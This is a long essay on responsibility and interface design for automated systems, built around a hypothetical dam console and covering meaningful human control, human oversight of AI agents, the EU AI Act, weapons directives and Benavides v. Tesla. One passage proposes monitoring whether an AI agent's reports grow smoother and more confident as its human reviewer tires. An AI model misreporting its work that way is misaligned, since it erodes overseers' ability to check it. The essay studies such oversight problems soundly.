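The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". Suppose a program learns to manage the dam from years of releases, and one night it opens the gates in a way that its makers could not have predicted and the operator could not control. It would be unfair to blame anyone, although something has gone badly wrong. *Responsibility and Automated Decision Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) explains how this gap arises when a system decides mostly by itself, because responsibility usually requires both control and knowledge.

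The philosopher Seumas Miller, writing about autonomous weapons, argues that unpredictability does not remove moral responsibility. If commanders know that a weapon may behave unpredictably and deploy it anyway, they are responsible for the unjust harm that results, and designers, manufacturers and operators who knew share that responsibility. Miller (2025) accepts that the law may still have a gap.

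Whether the designer is at fault depends on what he has to foresee. If he must foresee the release on that particular night, Matthias is right. If he need only foresee that the program will sometimes open gates when it shouldn't, he is at fault for selling it without a siren. The less demanding requirement seems correct, because we don't excuse a man who fires into a crowd on the ground that he couldn't tell whom he would hit. There may still be cases in which everyone took reasonable care and somebody died. Those resemble ordinary accidents, and people's main duties are then to look after the victims and prevent a repetition. Van den Hoven cites the philosopher John Ladd for this forward-looking idea of responsibility, in which everyone who can make a difference is responsible for doing so.

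The responsibility gap is also a smaller problem for interfaces than for the machines they control. A learning program may have learned its own way to manage the lake, but a person usually decided that the console would show no camera feed and give the operator thirty seconds to veto an action.

### Objections

Dozens of people may have worked on a console, and each can say that someone else made the decision that mattered. Nissenbaum replies that people confuse accountability with the duty to pay compensation. Several parties can divide compensation so that each pays less, but blame doesn't divide this way, and several people can all be fully accountable for one harm. Full accountability seems too severe for the junior artist who drew the green light, since she may have known nothing about the campers. It is more plausible for whoever approved the design, and for the company. If the company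 can't say who approved the design, it has failed in a duty it owed to everyone else.

Companies can also object that the deployer controls how a system is used. The dam's owner decides how long the shifts are, what training operators get and whether to buy the version with the camera. Brey points out that when a technology fits its surroundings badly, people can change either one. If low bridges keep buses off a road, a city can raise the bridges or buy lower buses. Deployers therefore bear much of the responsibility, and most of the blame if they ignore clear advice about how to use a system. But they can follow such advice only if they get it, so designers owe it to them. APACHE's designers met this obligation when they told hospitals to use the score for consultation only. AECL did the opposite when it assured clinics that overdoses were impossible. Uber was both designer and deployer,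 so it could not blame a separate deployer.

People can accept a risk only if they know about it, so it isn't enough to reply that users are adults who chose the product, or at least the job. Therac-25 operators complained that entering treatment data took too long, and AECL let them copy it by pressing a single key repeatedly, a change that figured in several accidents. Nobody had told the operators about the risk of faster data entry, and their patients hadn't chosen it. Friedman and colleagues list what informed consent requires online, including accurate disclosure of harms and benefits, comprehension, voluntariness and a real chance to decline. They found that web browsers in 1999 still failed to meet these standards, because the default settings accepted every cookie (a small file by which a site can recognise a visitor) without telling the user.

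Lastly, designers may say that they couldn't foresee how people would misuse the system, which is often true of the details. AECL's designers couldn't be expected to predict that an operator would type "x" and quickly correct it to "e". But anyone could have predicted that operators would mistype and correct themselves, and that they would stop worrying about a message they saw forty times a day. A designer who has received an accident report can also no longer claim ignorance. The excuse is strongest when the misuse is deliberate. If the console plainly warns that people will have no siren and the manager orders the release anyway, most of the blame is hers.

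### May a designer make people feel more responsible than they are?

Designers who want careful operators might be tempted to make them feel in control without giving them real control. People with several buttons felt more responsible for a drone crash that no button could prevent, so an extra button that does nothing might keep the dam operator alert and the campers safer.

A feeling of responsibility can also be appropriate without fault. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. The driver will feel a regret that no bystander feels, and we would think less of him if he did not. So if an operator feels worse about a harm than her degree of fault would justify, that alone does not mean the designers did wrong.

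Williams's driver, however, knows what happened, while the operator with the unconnected button has a false belief about her own power. If she thinks pressing "no" will keep the gates shut, she won't telephone the site or sound the siren. The people the illusion was meant to protect could therefore die because of it. She would also blame herself, and the company could blame her, for a death she couldn't have prevented.

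One useful test is whether the method would still work if users understood it. Telling people that they will have to justify their decisions passes, because it is true. Airport software that inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray scans also passes, because screeners know about the images and so have a reason to keep looking. The camera on the gravel bar passes too. It may make the operator feel much more responsible, but only by showing her who is there. An unconnected button fails, because it would lose its effect as soon as she learned that it was unconnected.

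An illusion that demonstrably saved lives and had no honest substitute would be harder to reject, because rejecting it would mean letting people drown to keep an operator's beliefs accurate. None of the experiments has found such a case, and a designer who thought he had one could still tell operators in general terms that some of the requests they see are drills. At the very least, nobody should use the illusion as evidence against an operator, and after an accident the company should tell her at once that her button did nothing.

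### The duties that remain

Operators depend on the screen for what they know, so designers owe them the facts they need to make a responsible decision, in a form they can grasp in the time available. A dam console, for example, should show who is downstream. Designers also owe both operators and the deployer a plain account of what each message means and what the system can't detect. The deployer relies on that account to set shifts and training.

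People's beliefs about their own power guide what they do next, so designers must not offer choices that change nothing or treat silence during a ten-second window as consent.

Operators predictably get tired, lose attention and defer to computers, so designers have to plan for this. Reminding operators to be careful is not enough. Where one lapse could kill someone, designers need to provide a safeguard that works without the operator's attention, such as an interlock or, at a dam, a siren that sounds before any gate moves. The people downstream never agreed to rely on the operator staying alert.

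Only the company hears from every customer, so it must collect reports of failures, look for patterns and warn everybody who uses the system. It must also record who approved the design and what the console displayed. Otherwise investigators will tend to blame the last person who touched the controls.

These are duties of care, so someone can still be harmed even if a designer fulfils them all. If an operator has the camera, the siren and twenty minutes to act, but floods the campers because she is in a hurry, the designer has a good defence.

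## Design principles for keeping human control meaningful

A company that gives the dam operator a camera, a siren and twenty minutes has clearly left her in control of the release. Most consoles are harder to judge, so their designers need a general test. The test that researchers discuss most came out of the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once launched.

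### From weapons to other machines

Critics feared that autonomous weapons would kill the wrong people and leave nobody responsible. Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, responded with the principle of "meaningful human control". Under this principle, people rather than computers and their algorithms should stay in control of decisions to use lethal force, and so stay morally responsible for them. The phrase gained support in the United Nations talks on these weapons, where states that disagreed about a ban could still agree that some human control was necessary.

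People could agree on "meaningful human control" partly because the phrase was vague. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) complained that nobody had a detailed theory of what it meant, so lawmakers and engineers could not work out what it required. They took it to exclude at least two kinds of token control. In the first, a person is present and able to act but lacks the information or options to affect what matters, as when the job is "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". In the second, a person affects the outcome but cannot judge what the machine can do.

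Researchers have since applied the idea to automated cars, surgical robots and medical diagnosis, and *Human-controllable AI* (2025) uses it as a guide for AI systems in general.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven started from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of everyday responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. For example, a man with agoraphobia may see that he ought to go into the street to help someone and still be unable to leave the house. We excuse him because his phobia does not respond to the reason he recognises. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, so they apply both requirements to the people and the machine together. They call the two resulting necessary conditions for meaningful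 human control tracking and tracing.

Under the tracking condition, the system must be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, and people must be able to demonstrate and verify that it is, however many devices or layers of software stand between a person and the final effect.

A system responds to a reason only if a change in the reason would change its behaviour, so a good record is not enough to show that it does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies and seemed never to make a mistake. It had learned to look for snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves, and would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A gate program could go wrong in the same way if it learned from old logs in which crews seldom released water at weekends, when most campers come. It might never have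 flooded anyone and yet respond only to the day of the week, in which case it would open the gates on a Tuesday with a family on the gravel bar. To find out, the designer has to simulate a family on a Tuesday and see whether the gates stay shut.

The reasons a system responds to need not be the operator's own. An automated car should follow society's traffic rules, even if its driver interprets them differently. Similarly, a program that never opens a gate without sounding the siren responds to the public's reasons, even when it frustrates an impatient manager. Whose reasons count is a moral question, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people who agree on the tracking condition may still disagree about whether a given system meets it.

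The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, its capabilities and possible effects. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately blame or otherwise judge them for those effects. The name comes from the way we trace responsibility back in time. A drunk driver may be incapable of controlling the car when it crashes, but is responsible for the earlier decision to drink before driving.

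The same person must understand the system's limits and accept responsibility for its use. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example, a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use. The commanders accept that duty but overestimate what the weapon can do. Nobody intends any misuse, but the weapon is still outside meaningful human control. A dam would have the same problem if its programmers knew that the lake gauge sometimes sticks, but the operator responsible for releases trusted it.

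Neither condition requires a person to operate the system directly. Some critics of autonomous weapons say a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Others reply that commanders keep control if they follow proper targeting procedures before launch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that people can exercise control from a distance, but they doubt that commanders can yet do it well. A commander would have to judge, among other things, whether the weapon can obey the laws of war in that particular place, whether staff could switch it off at once and whether the enemy could tamper with its software.

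Designers can also change the surroundings so that hard cases rarely arise. A car that can't deal safely with cyclists may remain under control if it has a lane to itself. At the dam, the owner could close the gravel bar to campers in the rainy season.

A system can meet both conditions and still be used to do great wrong. If a commander chooses an unlawful attack because it suits the plan, and knowingly uses a weapon that can't tell soldiers from civilians, the weapon responds to the commander's reasons and the commander understands the weapon. Meaningful human control makes it fair to hold the commander responsible, but it doesn't protect the civilians.

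### Four properties of a controllable system

Tracking and tracing are still too abstract to design a console from. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) tried to make them more practical by proposing four properties that a design team can work on. The group, which included van den Hoven, developed the properties through discussion among engineers, designers and philosophers. They illustrated the properties with automated cars and hiring software but did not test them on a working system.

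The system should have an explicit "moral operational design domain". Carmakers use "operational design domain" to mean the roads, weather and traffic in which automated driving works. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues extend the term to include the situations in which a system ought to operate. A hammer, for example, can be used as a weapon but shouldn't be. The dam's designers likewise have to decide whether its program should open the gates on a holiday night, even if it can.

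The people and the machine should also have compatible models of the task, of each other's abilities and of who is in charge. A crash becomes likely when the driver believes the car is steering but the software has left the steering to the driver.

The third property is that people have the ability and authority to act on their responsibility. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt the rule that a person's authority should not exceed their ability, and their responsibility should not exceed their authority. (One later sentence in the paper reverses the first half, apparently by mistake.) An operator who is allowed to overrule the program but has only ten seconds to do it has more authority than ability. If the rota also makes her answerable for releases she can't stop, her responsibility exceeds her authority. A car that alerts its driver only at the last second breaks the rule, and so does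 a hiring process in which a manager has the final say but merely signs the software's list.

Finally, the machine's actions should have explicit links to the decisions of people who know that they are responsible. Anyone making a morally important decision about the system should be aware of its importance when they make it, even if the machine will carry it out much later. After any outcome, an investigator should be able to find the human decisions that led to it, so the logs must include designers' and managers' decisions as well as the operator's.

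Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues claim that a system that entirely lacks one of these properties is not under meaningful human control, but that a system with all four may still fall short. They do not say how much of each property is enough. A company could therefore improve its console slightly on all four and announce that it had designed for meaningful control, and the properties alone would give no basis for disputing the claim.

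### What the person at the controls needs

A system can meet the tracing condition through a chief engineer who understands it and accepts the blame, even if the operator on duty is helpless. That may be acceptable if the company doesn't rely on the operator, but it usually does, and then she has to be able to do the job.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, by Sarah Sterz and her colleagues, defines four conditions for effective oversight. An overseer has causal power if she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. She has epistemic access if she knows enough about her situation, including the risk and an action that would reduce it. She has self-control if she can choose any action open to her and carry it out, which a severely sleep-deprived person can't. She has fitting intentions if she wants to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other people's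 interests.

According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions are together enough for moral responsibility. They summarize effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. A racist who supervises university admissions software and marks down black applicants is therefore fully responsible but completely ineffective. It also follows that if an operator is blameless because she lacked power or knowledge, a company that called her its safeguard can't consistently maintain that the safeguard was working.

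How much power a human overseer needs depends on the job. A person supervising a factory robot needs a stop button, while someone on an admissions committee may need only the freedom to ignore the software's ranking. A working stop button gives the supervisor a real option even if stopping the production line is expensive. If the button is broken, the supervisor has only what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option".

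Designers and deployers can discourage an operator's good intentions, though designers can't create them. A recruiter who must both find the best candidates and check the software for unfairness has a reason to overlook unfairness. Operators who must file a report only when they overrule the machine may agree with it to avoid explaining themselves. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops where participants helped design oversight interfaces, adds that satisfying work makes good intentions more likely.

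### Finding out whose reasons matter

Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant reasons, so someone has to identify those reasons. Value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and her colleagues developed, offers a way to do this while the design can still change. Designers using the method go back and forth between three kinds of investigation as they learn more.

In the conceptual investigation, designers ask whom the system will affect, directly or indirectly, what those people value and what to do when the values conflict. At the dam, those affected would include the campers, the town that depends on the dam holding, and the operator, who has an interest in not being blamed for what she can't prevent. In the empirical investigation, designers find out how people behave and what they care about. Campers may say that they can't hear the siren over the river. In the technical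 investigation, designers examine how existing features support or undermine these values and build new features that support them better.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues recommend recording the results as a hierarchy, from a broad value to a concrete requirement. "No release should drown anyone" might become "everyone on the bar gets a warning and time to leave", and then "a siren that campers can hear at the far end of the bar sounds twenty minutes before any gate moves". The campers can dispute each step, which is much harder if they see only the finished console. The method does not determine which value should take priority, and the hierarchy can look complete even if the designers never consulted the campers.

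### Features, and the evidence for them

*Visible system state.* Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), says that for people to control a weapon, its interface must let them observe its status, predict its behaviour and direct it. Their awareness has three levels, in which they perceive the elements of the situation, then understand what those mean, and then foresee what will happen next. A dam console that shows the lake at 143 metres supports the first level, and one that shows when a surge will reach a point downstream supports the third.

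Displaying a machine's uncertainty has some experimental support. Puscas reports studies in which people performed better, and took over from the machine more successfully, when it showed how uncertain it was. But the number can be useless in some settings. An operator told that a target is 87% likely to be legitimate still has to decide whether that is enough to kill someone. Explanations can also lead people to trust a machine they should check, or add to their work during combat. Puscas warns against equating "readily understandable" with simple, because a simple display may hide complexity that the operator has to deal with.

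*Time to decide.* The case for giving operators enough time to decide is strong, but it comes mostly from accidents and from reasoning about what people need. Sterz and colleagues note that time pressure first deprives overseers of knowledge and, if they have only a split second to overrule the system, of power as well. No single number of seconds is right for every case. One expert whom Puscas interviewed described command centres where nothing happens for long periods and then something suddenly does, and said that making sense of it is difficult however good the interface is. Designers therefore have to time operators who have been idle, since people who know that a test is about to start will be much quicker.

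*Power to stop and reverse.* The holding area that Zhong and colleagues tested lets users stop and reverse a software agent's changes to files. At the dam, the operator cannot take back released water, so the nearest equivalent would be to open the gates in small steps. The first step would then do little harm, and the operator could still stop the rest.

*Risk-based prompts.* To reduce approval fatigue, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose setting limits within which an agent may act alone, requiring explicit verification before consequential steps, and grouping related actions for review. Nobody has yet shown that less frequent prompts are enough to solve the problem.

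Sterz and colleagues describe a related method in which software proposes a set of answers that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability. A person chooses from the set unless it has only one answer, in which case the software decides alone. On certain tasks, people who chose from such a set were more accurate than people who chose freely. The method also avoids asking anyone to approve a single option, a task that made Faas and colleagues' participants feel less responsible. However, the experiments measured accuracy. A small error rate that is acceptable for sorting photographs may also be far too high for opening gates.

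*Deliberate friction.* An interface can make people record their own view before it shows them the machine's, let them choose whether to see the machine's advice at all, or ask at an important moment, "What evidence would change your mind?" According to Sterz and colleagues, research shows that making people think about a case for a while before deciding partly counteracts the machine's influence, though people like such systems less. Holbrook's experiments with the robot adviser showed that writing down a view first does not eliminate that influence.

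*Records of who decided what.* Logs that link outcomes to designers' and managers' decisions are still only a proposal. There is better evidence for making operators justify their decisions, though it comes from students, not professional pilots. If only operators who disagree with the system must write a report, they have an incentive to agree, so a sensible log would include a short reason for either choice.

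Mitchell and colleagues think that supervising AI agents weakens the attention and skill it requires, so they add measures to preserve both over months. Deployers would enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks, have them regularly do the work without AI, and keep anyone who profits from an approval out of the decision. They would also insert known errors, called "canaries", to test whether anyone is still checking, much as airports test screeners with images of fake weapons. Software could monitor for warning signs, such as review times that don't rise when the agent's work becomes more complex.

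The position paper by Mitchell and colleagues reports no new experiments. Some of its measures draw on older research, but two are new: tracking whether reviewers stop asking for information when the stakes rise, and checking whether an agent's reports become smoother and more confident as its user tires. Mitchell and colleagues admit that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which a manager could use for other purposes, and that people may learn to satisfy the measures. For example, a reviewer who knows that quick approvals look bad can wait a minute before clicking.

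Puscas mentions that designers could use immersive, three-dimensional displays to reduce the operator's moral distance from the people affected, which bears on Cummings's moral buffer. This is only a suggestion, and the ladybird experiment is a reason not to expect much from vivid images.

### Two consoles for the dam

The conditions are easier to judge on particular designs. Both of these consoles have a human in the loop.

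| | Console A | Console B |
|---|---|---|
| What the operator sees | Lake level, planned gate angle, green light | Lake level and forecast, live view of the bar, time the surge would arrive, alert if a sensor fails |
| Time to respond | Thirty seconds | Twenty minutes |
| If she does nothing | The gates open | The siren sounds and a second operator gets a call; the gates open in small steps only if the dam is in danger |
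| If she refuses | The program tries again after five minutes | The gates stay shut until an operator lifts the hold, and the screen shows how long the dam can wait |
| How often it asks | Every gate movement, about forty times a night | Only for releases that would flood the bar |
| What it asks | "Approve?" | Who is on the bar, and why the release should or should not go ahead |
| What it records | Her name and the time | The plan, what the screen displayed, how long she had, her reason, and who set the program's limits |

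Console A fails the tracking condition. If a family pitched a tent on the bar at dusk, nothing in the program or on the screen would change. The operator also doesn't meet the conditions for effective oversight, even if her intentions are good. She doesn't know about the tent, and she has seen forty requests since midnight. Each refusal lasts five minutes, so she would have to go on refusing until morning to keep the gates shut.

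Console A might still meet the tracing condition if the company's chief engineer knows that the console takes no account of campers and realises that people will hold the company's engineers answerable for a drowning. We could then trace the flood to the chief engineer, but the log contains only the operator's name, so an investigator who relied on it would blame the wrong person.

On console B, the presence of a family makes a difference because the operator can see them, has time to act and can keep the gates shut. If the operator has fallen asleep, the siren warns the family. The record lists both the operator and the engineers who set the limits, and the operator can see what the system can't currently detect.

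Whether console B passes also depends on factors beyond the screen design. If the owner makes one person responsible for forty dams, she will nominally have twenty minutes but perhaps only thirty seconds in practice. If she is untrained, the experience of the US Army's Patriot crews suggests that she will in effect leave everything to the program. Console B is hypothetical, so anyone who built it would have to test it on real operators at three in the morning, for instance by adding a simulated tent to the camera feed during a drill.

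### Are people any good at last-second control?

Some critics think this effort focuses on the wrong moment. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Mary Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who went on to study interfaces, calls meaningful human control ill-defined and "possibly a red herring". Even a fully attentive person takes about half a second to see a problem and react, and people under stress and time pressure fail to weigh all the relevant information.

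One of her examples is from northern Iraq in 1994, when American F-15 pilots mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. Humans were in control throughout, but the controller talking to the F-15 pilots didn't know that another controller on the same radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the area.

Cummings would replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification", which has two layers. Senior people would first certify that a target is legitimate and under what conditions. Engineers would then have to prove, through rigorous testing, that the weapon identifies such targets and adapts to events better than humans would in similar circumstances, and that it can resist hacking. She also wants to end American weapons manufacturers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents. Her 2019 judgment that machine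 vision was nowhere near good enough for moving targets is now more dated than her proposed standard, because machine vision has improved greatly since.

Cummings's other example shows a weakness in certification. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists, because planners had the wrong coordinates for a warehouse about 500 yards away. The planners had time to prepare, and a review failed to catch the mistake. Cummings rightly replies that the line of accountability was at least clear, but certifiers also depend on their maps, and their approval covers only the conditions they anticipated. For this reason, Puscas argues that operators need a working interface so they can intervene when events invalidate the plan.

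Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also allow control long before the event, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. A certifier who understands the system and accepts responsibility for it meets their tracing condition. At the dam, the owner should certify beforehand that no release happens without a siren, and should not treat the operator's reflexes as a safety measure. The operator should still have a stop button, which costs little and may one day save somebody, provided that the company doesn't count on it when calculating the risk or use it to blame her afterwards.

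### Do operators keep the capacity to judge?

According to Puscas, the political theorist Elke Schwarz argued in 2021 that the UN talks treat technology as a tool over which its users keep full agency, which is misleading once systems take on part of the decision-making. Schwarz holds that people who work inside such systems gradually lose the capacity for moral judgement, because the system determines what they notice and what counts as a reason. If she is right, giving operators time and a veto isn't enough, since they will already think in the system's terms.

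The experiments in which cadets took advice from an AI or a robot support a modest version of this objection. But the effects they found were short-term, and no experiment has followed operators for years to see whether their moral judgement declines. Drone crews who feel guilty about strikes have evidently kept some of their moral judgement. The objection also applies to older institutions, since armies and hospitals have always taught their staff what to notice, and we still hold soldiers and nurses responsible.

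Schwarz's argument is nonetheless a good reason to be wary of friction as a remedy. A console prompt such as "Is the bar clear?" helps the operator with the danger its designers foresaw, but she may come to assume that there are no others. Designers can leave room for judgement by letting her refuse without choosing from a list of reasons, and by having her run the gates by hand on some shifts.

### One responsible person, or many?

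Tracing requires at least one person with the full understanding, and a large project may have no such person. Seumas Miller, who denies that autonomous weapons create a moral responsibility gap, relies instead on collective responsibility. On his view, the designers, commanders and operators who knowingly contribute to a joint undertaking are each responsible for the result, jointly with the others, even if none of them brought it about alone. Miller would find people to blame in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example of the programmers and commanders, because the programmers knew the weapon had limits and could have made sure the commanders knew too.

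That seems right about blame after the event, at least where people could easily have asked or told one another. It is riskier as a design principle. Engineers who share responsibility with two hundred colleagues may feel that very little of it is theirs, much like the participants in Klockmann and colleagues' experiment. One person who has the whole picture is more likely to stop a bad release than a group whose members each have only part of it.

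A second reply is that holding everybody who took part responsible is unfair to the operator of console A, who is the easiest to find. Sterz and colleagues also allow people to share responsibility for a risk, but only if each had the power, knowledge and self-control to deal with it. That would include the chief engineer, and the owner if it knew what the console left out, but not the operator. A company can accept Miller's view and still name one person, before the console goes into service, who understands the whole system and has the authority to withdraw it.

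## Laws and standards that put duties on interface design

Legal duties on interface design depend on the product, so the makers of infusion pumps, missile systems and shopping sites follow different rules. The maker of a dam console may have no specific rule to follow. Companies that make one person responsible for a whole console usually do so by choice.

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The broadest rule is Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. It covers "high-risk" systems, which include AI for hiring, credit decisions, policing and critical infrastructure, and AI safety components in products such as medical devices. The duty falls on the provider, which is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must build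 the system, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable those people to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, overrule it and stop it safely.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of the deployer, the organisation that uses a high-risk system. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, report serious incidents, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system poses a risk. At the dam, the provider would have to supply a working stop button and a screen that makes the program's plan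 understandable, while the owner would have to train the operator and let her use the button. Neither article requires any single person to meet the tracing condition by both understanding the system and accepting blame for it.

Neither duty applies yet. Both were due to start for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation came into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring and infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private utility could therefore buy a poor console in November 2027 and lawfully run it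 for years. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) describes a related duty that already applies, which requires providers and deployers to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI.

Several of the machines discussed so far fall outside Article 14. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. Cars and aircraft come under their own safety laws, and EU officials need only take the AI Act's requirements into account when they write new rules under those laws. The dam's program would count as high-risk if it were both an AI system and a safety component in the supply of water or electricity. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce its output. A program that opens the gates whenever the lake passes a fixed mark probably doesn't qualify, although its operator could be just as helpless as the operator of an AI system.

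The European Commission's *Article 43* lets providers of nearly all the listed kinds of system, including those for infrastructure, assess their own compliance through "internal control". Authorities can later fine providers or deployers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. Companies that follow the EU's official technical standards will be legally presumed to comply, and the delay was partly meant to give the standards committees time to finish those standards.

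### A duty to make people aware of a bias

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They doubt that it assigns the duty well, because the provider controls the screen and the instructions, but people also defer to machines when they are tired, overworked or badly trained, and the deployer controls those conditions. Article 26, on deployers' duties, doesn't mention automation bias. They argue that courts should read the two articles together, so that deployers must also deal with the causes they control.

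They also worry that providers will treat a warning as enough to meet the duty, such as a line in the manual saying that people tend to over-rely on AI. On-screen reminders made no difference in Skitka's experiment, so a line in a manual is unlikely to do better. Laux and Ruschemeier reply that Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, so the provider's measures have to work. That is the better reading, though no court has yet had the chance to adopt it.

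Under a stricter reading, providers who fear a fine for automation bias may design systems that encourage people to overrule them too often, which would harm the job applicants or patients whom the system had assessed correctly.

### Weapons

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. It binds the department and the armed services, and applies to manufacturers only indirectly, through the services' requirements. Weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Their interfaces must be readily understandable to trained operators, give feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

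The US Department of Defense enforces its own compliance with Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. Weapons have to go through realistic testing, and senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Human-supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attack don't need this review, although the Patriot accidents of 2003 involved a system of that kind. The directive sets no minimum time for a veto, so a ten-second window could satisfy it if officials considered that level of human judgment appropriate.

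The 2023 version took effect the day it was issued, but it is internal policy. The department can rewrite it without asking Congress, and families of people killed by a badly designed weapon can't sue over a breach of it.

### Medical devices

Regulators of medical devices have the most developed methods for testing interfaces. The international standard IEC 62366-1, published in 2015 and amended in 2020, sets out a process in which manufacturers describe who will use the device and where, identify mistakes that could hurt someone, test early versions of the interface, and evaluate the finished one with users. Without saying who is at fault, the standard defines a "use error" as something a user does, or fails to do, that leads to a result other than the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected.

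The standard is voluntary, but regulators accept it as evidence of a good process. Since May 2021, EU law has required manufacturers to reduce, as far as possible, the risk of use errors arising from a device's ergonomic features. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published guidance in 2016 on applying human factors to medical devices. The guidance doesn't bind companies, but FDA reviewers expect test results for devices whose misuse could cause serious harm. The FDA recommends testing critical tasks in realistic conditions with at least 15 people from each group of users, and it prefers design changes to warnings and training.

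Under such a test, if fifteen Therac-25 operators had seen "Malfunction 54" and several had pressed "P" to proceed, the manufacturer would have had to explain why that was safe. But if one user in twenty makes a particular mistake, a test with fifteen people has about a 46% chance of missing it. A session of an hour or two also can't reproduce the months of routine messages that led the Therac-25's operators to ignore them.

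Medical devices with AI safety components will also have to meet Article 14 from August 2028, unless the European Commission decides that medical-device law already gives equivalent protection.

### Manipulative design

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied to online platforms generally since February 2024, comes closest to banning pseudo-choices. It prohibits platforms such as social networks and marketplaces from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The Commission may issue guidance on particular practices, such as making one option more prominent, asking users again after they have chosen, and making it harder to cancel a service than to sign up. Small firms are exempt.

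National regulators enforce the rule, and the Commission supervises the largest platforms. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million for breaches including its blue checkmark. Anyone could buy the mark, and the Commission found that it misled people about whether X had verified an account.

Console A at the dam asks again five minutes after each refusal, which is very similar to the repeated requests mentioned in Article 25. But that article applies to online platforms, and neither a dam console nor a coding agent on a programmer's computer is one. EU law therefore protects a shopper from being worn down by pop-ups more clearly than it protects a dam operator from being worn down by a console, even though a tired operator's approval could cause someone to drown.

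### Benavides v. Tesla

Courts can judge an interface after an accident even if no regulation covers it. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides, aged 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

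On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash. WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, an account by a law firm that defends companies, describes this as the first American verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation. The jury assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and 67% to the driver, McGee, according to ifeng's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026). Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

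The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot was defective because Tesla let drivers use it on roads it wasn't built for and did too little to make sure they were watching. They also argued that Tesla had misled McGee about how safe the system was. Mary Cummings testified for them as an expert. Their lead lawyer told the jury that the name "Autopilot" showed Tesla's willingness to mislead people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a 2016 Tesla video, which turned out to be staged. The video, mentioned in the judge's pre-trial opinion, told viewers that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons".

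Tesla replied that McGee alone caused the crash. He was speeding and looking for his phone, and his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed, and in November it was still urging the appeals court to throw out the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

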